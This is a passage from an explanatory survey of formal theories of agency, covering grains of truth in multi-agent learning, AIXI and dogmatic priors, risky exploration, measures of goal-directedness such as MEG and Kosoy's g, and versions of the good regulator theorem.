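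The set of strategies that programs can compute with such an oracle includes every computable strategy and the best responses of Bayesians who are uncertain which strategy in the set they face. No ordinary program can compute the oracle's answers, but one can produce a series of guesses that converges on them, though it can never determine how close its guesses are.

Earlier results had suggested this was impossible. Dean Foster and Peyton Young considered games like matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A rational player chooses at random only if both sides seem exactly equally good, and a tiny random change to the payoffs would almost certainly break the tie. The players would then choose predictably, and at least one of them would fail to predict the other or fail to take advantage of the prediction. The construction avoids this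 problem because it has only countably many possible games, which rules out arbitrary small changes to the payoffs, and because the oracle can make the values of the two sides exactly equal.

The 2016 paper said that Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion follows for Bayesians who know the game, but didn't fully prove it. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues supply the proof and show that the players needn't know that the others are Bayesians. However, all the players must use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

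*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, so the grain of truth in their priors must include the truth about themselves. These agents converge to a state in which each does nearly as well as it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. An agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against its exact copy can cooperate, because it expects the copy to make the same choice.

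Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies prediction when only part of the world follows a learnable rule. Solomonoff induction predicts by combining all computable hypotheses, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. Suppose every second bit in a sequence repeats the one before it, and the other bits follow no computable rule. Standard Solomonoff induction can fail to learn even this repetition, but Kusum shows that a version with a reflective oracle learns it. The proof compares this predictor with a rival that predicts the repeated bits correctly and copies the predictor's forecasts for the rest. The rival is one of the predictor's own hypotheses, so the predictor's total loss can exceed the rival's by only a limited amount. All of that excess comes from the repeated bits, because the two make the same forecasts for the others.

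### Doing badly with a grain of truth

A bettor sees how the coin lands whichever side she backs, but most agents see only the results of the actions they take. For them, a grain of truth (giving the true environment some prior probability) may not be enough for success. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which extends Solomonoff induction to choosing actions. It considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and maximises expected reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal on average across these environments, but not in each one.

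The weights depend on which programming language we use to measure simplicity. This matters little for prediction, because changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the choice can greatly affect how an agent acts. For any computable policy, the paper constructs a "dogmatic prior", which gives a high probability to a world where the agent never gets any reward again once it departs from that policy. Until the agent departs, this world behaves exactly as the agent would otherwise expect, so following the policy never provides evidence against being in that world.

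Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the prior gives odds of ten to one in favour of the punishing world. The agent then expects disobeying to earn an average of at most 1/11 per step, or about 0.09, even if everything went perfectly in the other worlds. So it obeys for as long as it expects obedience to earn more than 0.1. If it gets 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy predicts only one bit in three correctly, it earns 1/3 per step and never switches to guessing at random, which would earn 1/2.

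The agent always assigns the true environment a positive probability, and it learns to predict what happens while it obeys. It is wrong only about what would happen if it disobeyed. Two such agents can make the same kind of mistake when they play matching pennies without knowing what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe one that always plays heads and another that repeats heads, heads, tails. Either could win every round by changing its strategy, but both believe changing would be disastrous.

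The obvious remedy is to make agents explore. In Thompson sampling, an agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents in an unknown game do this with the reflective-oracle environments, the probability that each is playing close to a best response tends to 1. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves a similar result for an agent that predicts its future rewards directly, without modelling its environment, and sometimes acts at random. This result also requires a grain of truth, but about the rewards that the agent's own policy will bring.

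But exploration can be fatal. If one of two actions kills the agent, and the agent chooses at random in 1 per cent of steps, its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is less than 1 per cent. The guarantees still hold, because they compare the agent with the best it could do from its current position. If it has fallen into a pit that it can't climb out of, staying there counts as optimal. Leike and Hutter make this point about a weaker guarantee of the same kind, and add that to meet it, an agent may have to explore in ways it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous.

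No way of learning can fully solve this problem. Suppose there are two doors, one leading to a lifetime of reward and the other to a lifetime without any, and nothing indicates which is which. Whichever door the agent chooses, there is a possible world in which that choice rules out any future reward. An agent can count on learning from its mistakes only if it can recover from them. Leike and Hutter note that Bayesian agents learn to act optimally in a class of environments where they can always return to any earlier state, provided they look further and further ahead.

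Otherwise, the agent needs help from someone who already knows the dangers. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that lets mentors take over when it needs to explore or when acting alone seems unsafe. The share of time it spends under their control falls towards zero. Even so, one of its performance guarantees depends on the prior probability it gives to the true environment.

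### Judging a policy across all possible worlds

So far we have started with an agent's beliefs and asked how well it will do. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem goes in the other direction, from how well a policy does in each possible world to the beliefs that would justify it. In the umbrella example, suppose the walker can also wear a coat:

| | Utility if it rains | Utility if it doesn't |
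|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 |
| Wear the coat | 2 | 6 |
| Leave the umbrella with probability 0.4, otherwise take it | 3 | 7 |

Choosing at random between taking and leaving the umbrella is better than wearing the coat in both kinds of weather, although neither umbrella option is on its own. The coat is therefore dominated, and no probability of rain would make it the best choice. It beats taking the umbrella only if the chance of rain is below 1/4, and it beats leaving the umbrella only if the chance is above 2/3. The other three policies are undominated, and each is best for some probability of rain.

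We can see why this holds generally by plotting each policy as a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities in the different worlds. Because the agent can randomise, the points form a shape with no dents or holes. If a policy is undominated, no part of the shape lies in the region where every coordinate is higher than that policy's, so we can draw a straight line (or a flat surface, with more than two worlds) between the shape and that region. The slope of the line gives the relative probabilities of the worlds, and the policy maximises expected utility under those probabilities.

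The simple version of the theorem assumes finitely many worlds, observations and actions. With infinitely many actions, the shape can have a curved edge, and some undominated policies are best only under beliefs that give some possible world zero probability. The theorem also takes the agent's utilities as given and uses expected utility to value random choices within each world, so it doesn't derive all of expected-utility theory.

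It also puts little constraint on the probabilities. Taking the umbrella is best for any chance of rain from 1/2 to 1. Leaving it at home is undominated even in a town where it rains every day, because it would be best in a dry one. The probabilities also needn't match the walker's own beliefs. If she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain and leaves the umbrella behind, she violates expected-utility theory, but her policy is still undominated.

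If there are enough possible worlds, the theorem rules out no policy. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is undominated across all computable environments. For any policy and any rival that acts differently in some situation, they describe a world that leads to that situation and then gives a reward of 1 forever for following the policy and 0 forever for anything else. The rival does worse in that world, so it doesn't dominate the policy. We can therefore infer something about success from a policy being undominated only if we can exclude such worlds or treat them as unlikely.

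### Agents who can't work everything out

The agents discussed so far can work out every consequence of their beliefs, which no real agent can do. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer propose a standard for agents with limited computing power that face a long series of decisions. In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. The standard compares the agent with hypotheses, which are quick programs that recommend an option and predict the reward from it.

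The agent must not overestimate its own rewards in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it by taking the actions it recommends, and may ignore it only if the rewards in these tests fall short of its predictions. No hypothesis has to describe the whole world correctly, so this standard doesn't require a grain of truth in Kalai and Lehrer's sense.

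One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction in every round. The hypotheses bid for the right to choose, the winner pays its bid and receives the reward, and those that overestimate their rewards run out of money. Suppose the agent can have 0.4 for certain, or a ticket that pays 1 if some remote digit of π is even. The digit is already fixed, but if no hypothesis can calculate it in time or find a pattern in such digits, the agent will learn to value the tickets at 0.5 and choose them. A hypothesis that predicted 0.9 from the tickets would soon run out of money.

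The standard can also be applied to agents that interact with other reasoners. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that agents who meet it can settle into cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, though other outcomes are possible too. But the tests compare the reward a hypothesis predicts for a round only with the reward received in that round. A hypothesis can therefore pass even if following it earns a high reward in one round by ruining every later one, so the standard doesn't protect an agent from irreversible mistakes.

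## Degrees of goal-directedness

The guarantees for bettors and Bayesian agents apply to systems already described in terms of beliefs and goals. With an unfamiliar system, we first have to find out whether that description fits. Every policy maximises some utility function, so asking whether the system maximises one doesn't help. Several researchers have therefore asked how much a goal helps to explain or predict what a system does, which can be a matter of degree.

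The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished different ways of predicting a system. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about how the system is built. In the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

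Newton's laws predict the curve of a thrown stone exactly, and adding "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't improve the prediction. A mechanical description of the neural network that picks moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal. Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. "It turns on the heating when the room is cold" and "it wants the room to be near the set temperature" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour.

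### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. A device, in their sense, follows a rule from inputs to outputs. An agent has a goal and usually picks the output that serves it best. If we think the two equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability of the behaviour averaged over a list of possible goals, and D is its probability averaged over a list of possible devices.

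They tried this on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move could depend only on its last move and on what was in front of it, which allows about 280 trillion different rules. An agent wanted to reach one of the balloons and made mistakes at some unknown rate. The experimenters chose the triangle's path, and the calculation gave these odds:

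| Path | Favoured hypothesis | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | Hundreds of millions to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The inefficient route is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one because it is much longer and so has more steps that the goal can explain. Neither hypothesis predicts the random path well, but the method has to divide all the probability between them.

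On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned round before reaching it and went to a different one. If we assume that agents keep the same goal throughout, this path favours a device by about a trillion to one. If we assume that agents can occasionally change goals, it favours an agent by even more. So the conclusion depends on which kinds of agent we include in the comparison.

If we try to avoid such choices by including every computable device and giving simpler ones more weight, we limit how much evidence we can find for an agent. One of these devices is a general-purpose planner with a goal written into it, which behaves exactly like an agent. If the planner takes 100 bits to write, the evidence for an agent can never exceed about 100 bits, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to slow programs. This can make everything look like an agent,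 because the agent hypothesis isn't penalised for the time its planning takes, so they also suggest doubling the penalty for complicated goals.

### Goals that are simpler than the behaviour

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a measure that compares a system's policy with other policies. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for something. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is some utility function U, and some beliefs ζ about the environment, such that

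K(π′) ≥ g + K(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ)

for every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility as π. The last term is a penalty for beliefs that are far from ζ₀, a standard prior that favours simple environments. Without it, we could make any policy look intelligent by assuming a world that punishes everything else.

We can also express g as a probability. Suppose we draw policies at random, with less weight on those that need longer programs. For a given goal and beliefs, g is then roughly

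−log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well as π) − K(U) − D(ζ₀‖ζ).

This is essentially Yudkowsky's measure applied to policies instead of outcomes, minus the cost of describing the goal and the beliefs.

A rock scores close to zero. g can't exceed the length of a policy's own program, because any policy does at least as well as itself, and a program for staying motionless needs only a few bits. A robot that plays back 1,000 bits of random twitches has a much longer program, but a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches is about as long, so the robot also scores close to zero. To score highly, a system needs a goal that is simple to describe but that no simple policy achieves as well as the system does.

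One difficulty is that g can be near zero even when a system seems to have done something remarkable, because "find the best policy for this goal" is itself a short program. Suppose a lock opens only to one 200-bit key, a description of the lock takes 50 bits, and the only way to find the key from the description is to try every possibility. A program of little more than 50 bits could contain the description and search for the key, so a system that enters the right key at once has a g of about 50 − 50 = 0.

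Kosoy's remedy was to count a program's computing time and memory as well as its length, so that searching through 2ⁿ possibilities counts about as much as storing n bits. The search program for the lock now counts as about 250 bits. Storing the key counts as only 200, so g is about 200 − 50 = 150. Kosoy later noticed that the original definition also works without counting time and memory if the agent's beliefs are the standard prior itself. No program can compute that prior exactly, so no short program can find the best policy.

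Changing the programming language changes g by at most a fixed amount, whereas it can completely change how AIXI behaves. But we may not be able to infer the goal from a high g. Kosoy conjectured that if a policy scored very high for two goals, pursuing either perfectly would also do well by the other. This would have limited the force of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that we can't infer preferences from behaviour alone. Kosoy came to think that the formal version was false, though some variant might be true. Like Fernandez's proposal, the measure assumes that the system is competent.

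### Would it act differently?

A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as any rock could, but it isn't trying to. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that Orseau and colleagues' method could wrongly classify such a rock as an agent, because the method uses only the system's actual behaviour. The paper proposes that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, whereas a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

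One of their examples is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square 90 per cent of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips and goes the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.3. Suppose an experimenter makes the ice worse, so that the mouse slips three-quarters of the time, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. Trying to go left now gets it the cheese with probability 0.7. If the mouse switches to trying to go left, it was choosing its direction because of where that would take it.

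Another experiment tests whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake. The experimenter makes the chance of getting cheese the same in both squares. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into an algorithm that labels the variables in a causal model as decisions, goals or neither. They prove that the labels are correct under several assumptions. One is that every agent still maximises expected utility after each change the experimenter makes, so the guarantee doesn't cover a mouse that adapts imperfectly. Another is that no two agents share a goal. If a person and a robot helper do share one, the algorithm labels them as a single agent.

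The test can also expose influence that a designer meant to prevent. Some researchers proposed rewarding a content recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks, so that it would have no reason to change people's opinions. But if engineers fit the model to past clicks, a change in how people respond to what they are shown would change the model and therefore the recommendations. By this test, the recommender would then be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

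### How well does a goal predict?

The causal test gives a yes-or-no answer, which can depend on which variables someone classes as events and which as the mechanisms behind them. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which is meant to avoid this choice and stay closer to Dennett's idea of prediction.

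To work out what a goal predicts, they need a model of how agents of different abilities would pursue it. For each level of expected utility that a policy could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so as not to assume anything else about the agent. When there is a single decision, this policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β·EU), where EU is the action's expected utility. Ortega and Braun's antelope follows the same kind of rule when its habits are uniform. The score for a policy π is how much better the best of these models predicts its decisions than random guessing does:

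MEG = max over β of E[Σ (ln π_β(d) − ln(1/n))].

The sum is over π's decisions, π_β(d) is the probability the model gives to decision d, and n is the number of options.

Suppose a mouse can see which of two directions the cheese is in and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8·ln 0.8 + 0.2·ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing averages ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. If the mouse always went towards the cheese, it would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. If it moved at random, it would score 0.

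Doubling the utilities leaves the score unchanged, because halving β compensates. β can also be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 too. MacDermott and colleagues think it reasonable for the score to reflect how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, whether it gets the cheese or avoids it. They add that anyone who disagrees could make the score negative for a policy that does worse than random.

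If we don't know the goal, we can choose some variables that the system might care about and take the highest score over all utility functions of those variables. This makes long-term goals easier to detect than one might expect, because if a system's choices can affect next week only through their effects on tomorrow, the system must score at least as highly for tomorrow's variables as for next week's.

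MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares where an agent walks from one top corner to the other. The squares between them are a cliff, and wind sometimes blows the agent an extra square towards it. The agent gets 10 points in the goal square, and loses 10 on the cliff and 1 anywhere else. In one experiment, they mixed random moves into a good policy:

| Share of random moves | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility function found |
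|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |

Both scores fall as the moves become more random, as they should. The true reward probably scores so much lower because a model that aims for it seldom makes costly mistakes, while these policies made mistakes as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. The measure therefore requires an assumption about how agents make mistakes.

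In the other experiment, the agents were optimal but the goal grew from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8, before rising slightly to 18.9. An easier goal predicts less about an agent's behaviour because more policies achieve it. If two of four routes are equally good and an agent always takes the same one, the model still gives each of the two a probability of one half, so the agent scores ln 4 − ln 2 instead of ln 4. The score for the best utility function found stayed between 32 and 36, because the agents always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted their behaviour better than the true reward did. With one goal square, this score was 34.3, below the 37.8 for the true reward, presumably because the search can stop before finding the best utility function.

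### Four verdicts on a thermostat

Suppose a thermostat takes ten readings. The weather makes the room too cold at five of them and too warm at the other five, whatever the thermostat did before. Each time, it can turn the heating on or off, and it always makes the choice that brings the room back to a comfortable temperature.

Orseau and colleagues' method treats a device as having a separate unknown chance of turning on the heating for each kind of reading. If all values of these chances are equally likely beforehand, the device responds the same way to all five cold readings with probability 1/6. The same is true of the other five readings, so the whole record has probability 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. An agent that wants a comfortable room has one unknown error rate, so it gets all ten right with probability 1/11. If comfort is the only goal considered, the probability that the thermostat is an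 agent is 77 per cent. If comfort is one of ten equally likely goals and the others fit badly, that probability drops to about 25 per cent.

Kosoy's g is close to zero for the thermostat, as it is for the rock, because "on when cold, off when warm" is at least as short as any description of the goal. This result depends on giving simple policies more weight. Suppose the thermometer could show 100 different temperatures, and we drew policies by tossing a coin for each temperature to decide whether the heating is on or off. Only one policy in 2¹⁰⁰ would do as well as the thermostat, so it would seem to have about 100 bits of intelligence before we subtracted the length of the goal's description.

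To apply the causal test, we replace the heater with a cooler. An ordinary thermostat will keep turning the cooler on in a cold room, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They reach the same two conclusions about most AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, which stop adapting once training ends.

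MEG gives the thermostat the maximum score of 0.69 per reading for room temperature. Its score for the electricity bill is zero, because the heating is on half the time and no preference about the bill predicts when. However, if we had observed it only on cold days, when the heating was always on, maximising the bill would have scored as highly as keeping the room comfortable.

| | Verdict on the thermostat | What we need to know | What we have to choose |
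|---|---|---|---|
| Agent or device | 77 or 25 per cent likely to be an agent | A record of its inputs and outputs, and how its actions affect the room | The lists of goals and devices, and a model of mistakes |
| Kosoy's g | About 0 bits | Its whole policy | How to weight policies, and what to charge for computing |
| Causal test | Not an agent, unless we include its designers | How it responds when its actions have new effects | The variables, and where the system ends |
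| MEG | 0.69 per reading, the maximum | Its policy or a record of its behaviour, and what other policies would do in the same room | The variables it might care about, and a model of mistakes |

The results differ partly because the methods use different comparisons. MEG measures how well a goal predicts the thermostat's behaviour compared with random guessing, and even a simple rule easily beats random guessing. The agent-or-device method compares the goal with such simple rules, so it places the thermostat near the borderline, as Dennett did.

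### Does the choice of description matter too much?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. One of their arguments is that the same goal can be described more or less finely. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, to eat now or save for later. The thermostat raises the same problem, because "keep the room at 20 degrees" and "keep the sensor at 20 degrees" predict the same behaviour until someone holds an ice cube against the sensor.

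They also object that in a maze without any cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other, MEG would count every policy as equally goal-directed. This is true, but every policy would score zero, which is sensible if the score measures evidence. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may mean only that we chose the wrong variables. They also point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if we allow any utility function over its own actions. This is Shah's construction again, so the measure is informative only if we leave the system's actions out of the variables in the utility function.

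Kenton and colleagues accept that their labels depend on the variables in the model. If we leave out the cheese, for example, the mouse's position becomes its goal. Two people who choose the same variables and run the same experiments will still get the same answer, so the results aren't a matter of opinion, but they have to state their choices along with the score.

An agent's goals are harder to identify when other agents are involved. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice that compete for the same cheese and can each see where the other goes. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell or it may be bluffing. To tell what it wants, we have to consider what it expects the other mouse to do, which depends on what the other mouse expects of it. Game theory offers ways to solve such problems, but the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

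Poor performance can also hide a goal when there is only one agent, since a mouse may want the cheese but be unable to find it. Tom Everitt and colleagues propose measuring an agent's abilities separately in controlled tests, then comparing its behaviour with the best that an agent with those abilities could do. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera looked for goal-directedness inside AI models instead. They trained classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether its training had rewarded it rarely or often, and took rare rewards as a sign of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that we would still have to decide how finely to describe the goals such a classifier detects.

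## Whether reliable success requires beliefs and goals inside the system

We can score a system's goal-directedness from its behaviour alone, but we might also want to know what is inside it. Scott Garrabrant asked whether anything that behaves like an agent must also be built like one, and in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* Altair asks under what conditions this would follow. For decision theory, the question is whether a system that succeeds in many different situations must contain something like probabilities and utilities.

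### A table with every answer

The obvious counterexample is a giant lookup table that lists an action for every possible history of observations. If someone fills it in with the actions of an excellent agent, the table will do as well as the agent, although it only looks up actions and carries them out. The philosopher Ned Block described such a table for conversation in 1981. It stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length, so it would pass for a person within that length.

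Nobody could build such a lookup table. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) puts the number of rows at 10⁴⁰⁰ for conversations of 100 words with a vocabulary of 10,000, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Scott Aaronson points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that the table works, but the resources it needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Compression doesn't prevent this growth. According to *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, even a table with optimally encoded entries gets larger as the number of entries grows. To shrink it further, we would need a rule that generates the entries, and a program that applies such a rule is no longer a table.

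So a limit on size excludes the giant table but allows many other systems. A thermostat needs a table with only two rows. A chess program could rely on thousands of rules of thumb about good moves without ever looking ahead. A small system that does well in a vast number of situations must exploit some regularity in them, but it can do so without predicting outcomes and comparing their values.

Training can also exclude tables. Suppose a system just records what worked in each situation it has met. After a trillion conversations it has at most 10¹² of the 10⁴⁰⁰ rows, so it will almost never have a row for a new conversation. Success in new situations therefore rules out a table built this way, but not one filled in by somebody who already knew the answers. Garrabrant allows for that case in the longer version of his conjecture, where the agent-like structure may be in the program, in its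 history, or in the process that brought the program to our attention.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Alfred Harwood notes in *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* that the paper has more than 1,700 citations and that people still argue about whether it supports its title.

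For Conant and Ashby, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. A good regulator gives the outcome the lowest possible entropy. Suppose a lock-keeper on a canal finds the river normal on half of all days and high on the other half. On normal days the water in the lock is always 2 metres deep. On high days she tosses a coin to choose between two gate settings, one that makes the water 2 metres deep and one that makes it 3. The depth is then 2 metres on three days in four, with an entropy of 0.81 bits, and she could reduce this to zero by always choosing the first setting. In general, if a regulator mixes responses to the same state that lead to different outcomes, it can lower the entropy by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common. A good regulator therefore varies its response to a state only when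 the outcome is the same either way, and Conant and Ashby regard that variation as unnecessary complexity.

Without unnecessary randomness, a regulator's response is a function of the system's state, which is all that "model" means in the good regulator theorem. If a river always ended up at the same depth when its sluice gates stayed shut, a keeper who never touched the gates would count as a model of the river. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* judges the theorem correct but trivial.

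Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) repaired the theorem in stages, first replacing low entropy with high expected utility. Wentworth saw this mainly as a more familiar way to put it. One commenter thought the difference was serious, because streets that are always full of garbage also have low entropy. Another replied that "good" here means good at keeping things regular, and that Conant and Ashby had been open about this. Even so, a theorem about regulators that are good in this sense doesn't show what success requires.

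Conant and Ashby's proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state directly. Wentworth lets the keeper see only her gauges. If two sets of readings imply the same probabilities for the river's possible states, they pose the same decision problem, so an optimal keeper who doesn't vary her response needlessly will respond to both in the same way. Her response is then a function of those probabilities. Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later extended the original theorem to imperfect knowledge and noise. But Wentworth's argument so far shows only that the keeper behaves like someone who works out the probabilities, and she might instead be following a printed chart that gives the gate settings for each set of readings.

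### A note for the morning

Wentworth splits the information into two parts so that the system has to represent probabilities internally. Suppose a night keeper reads the gauges and leaves a note for the day keeper, who never sees the readings. The readings imply a flood risk of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, depending on the night. If the cargo is always timber, which is worth moving when the risk is above 0.6, the note need only contain "move" or "leave". But if the cargo might instead be flour, which is worth moving when the risk is above 0.3, and nobody knows which it is until morning, the note must distinguish all three risks. Flour should be moved at 0.5 but not at 0.2, and timber at 0.8 but not at 0.5. If paper is scarce, the night keeper will leave out everything else, such as which gauge gave the warning.

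Wentworth proves this for any regulator that makes optimal decisions, has to carry information forward from an earlier time, and stores as little as possible. The later information determines which problem the regulator faces, and the possible problems must be varied enough that any two different probability distributions give different best answers to at least one of them. What the regulator stores must then correspond exactly to the probabilities.

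This conclusion does concern the inside of the system, but only the information there. The note could be just the word "red", "amber" or "green". The conclusion also requires the system to be perfectly optimal and perfectly economical, and real systems are neither. Readers applied the idea to neural networks, treating the training data as the gauges, the weights as the note and each new input as the morning's news. One reader conceded that some features of the world might never matter during training, but expected the weights to hold information about those that did.

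### The doorstop and the detective

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator, by changing what it means to have a model. They consider deterministic systems that move in steps. An observer chooses which combined states of the agent and its environment count as good. The agent is a good regulator if, from at least one starting point, the combined system stays in this good set forever. The observer then picks a regulating set R, a part of the good set that the system never leaves once inside.

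Suppose a heater warms a room by one degree per step when it is on, and the room cools by one degree per step when it is off. A thermostat turns the heater on at 21 degrees or below and off at 22 or above, and the good set is every temperature from 19 to 25. R can then contain "on" with 19 to 21 degrees and "off" with 22 to 25. The observer reads the thermostat's beliefs from R:

belief in state x = all environment states y such that (x, y) is in R.

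When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is between 19 and 21 degrees. Its beliefs have to change reasonably as readings come in, and they do, because the system never leaves R. If the heater is on and the thermometer shows 20, an ideal reasoner would conclude that the room is at exactly 20 degrees. The thermostat keeps the vaguer belief, which the definition permits as a kind of forgetting.

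The same theorem implies that a doorstop has a model. A doorstop has only one internal state, so it has a single, unchanging belief that "the door is somewhere in R". Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose internal states change with every clue. They also stress that the model depends partly on the observer, who decides where the agent ends, what counts as good and which R to use. The theorem therefore can't show that a thermostat contains beliefs in any sense that a doorstop doesn't.

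### Altering the environment

The theorems on good regulators concern one system and one task. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must have learned if it keeps doing well when someone alters its environment. They describe the environment with a causal model, which specifies which variables influence which others and with what probabilities.

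Suppose a gardener decides each night whether to cover her seedlings. Covering them costs 1, and a frost costs 4 if they are uncovered, so she should cover them when the chance of frost is above 1/4. An experimenter wants to find the chance of frost with the greenhouse vent open. He tells her that he will prop the vent open with probability q, and will otherwise heat the greenhouse so that there is no frost. She has to decide before finding out which he did. If p is the unknown chance, her chance of frost is q·p. He raises q from zero, and she starts covering the seedlings at q = 1/2, so

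½ · p = ¼, and p = ½.

When the vent is shut, he replaces the heater with a cooler that guarantees frost. She stops covering the seedlings when q passes 5/6, which gives a chance of 0.1. Since he set the vent himself, the difference between 0.5 and 0.1 shows that the vent affects frost, and isn't just open more often on cold nights.

Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all environments, experiments like these recover every causal link and probability among the variables that affect the agent's utility, including variables the agent never observes. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the results but not their average. If the agent isn't quite optimal, the errors grow in proportion to its regret while the regret is small. For example, if the gardener may lose up to 0.1 on average by switching too early or too late, the experimenter's estimate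 of p will be between about 0.45 and 0.56. The experimenter may also miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt measured how both kinds of error varied with regret in 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables.

The assumptions are demanding. The agent must know what has changed, and must do well after every local change to every variable and every random mixture of such changes. The experimenter must know the agent's utility function. The agent's decision must not affect the result by changing anything else in the environment, just as covering the seedlings does not change the frost. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan removed this last restriction in 2025, for sequences of decisions.

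### Either-or goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. By "world model" they mean an estimate of the chance of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action. The term is ambiguous, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, and people also use it for programs that generate video.

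The environment has finitely many states, and the probabilities of moving between them don't change over time. The agent sees the state, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions. It receives a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. The only requirement on its performance is that it succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible policy would, on every such goal. It doesn't need to be rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

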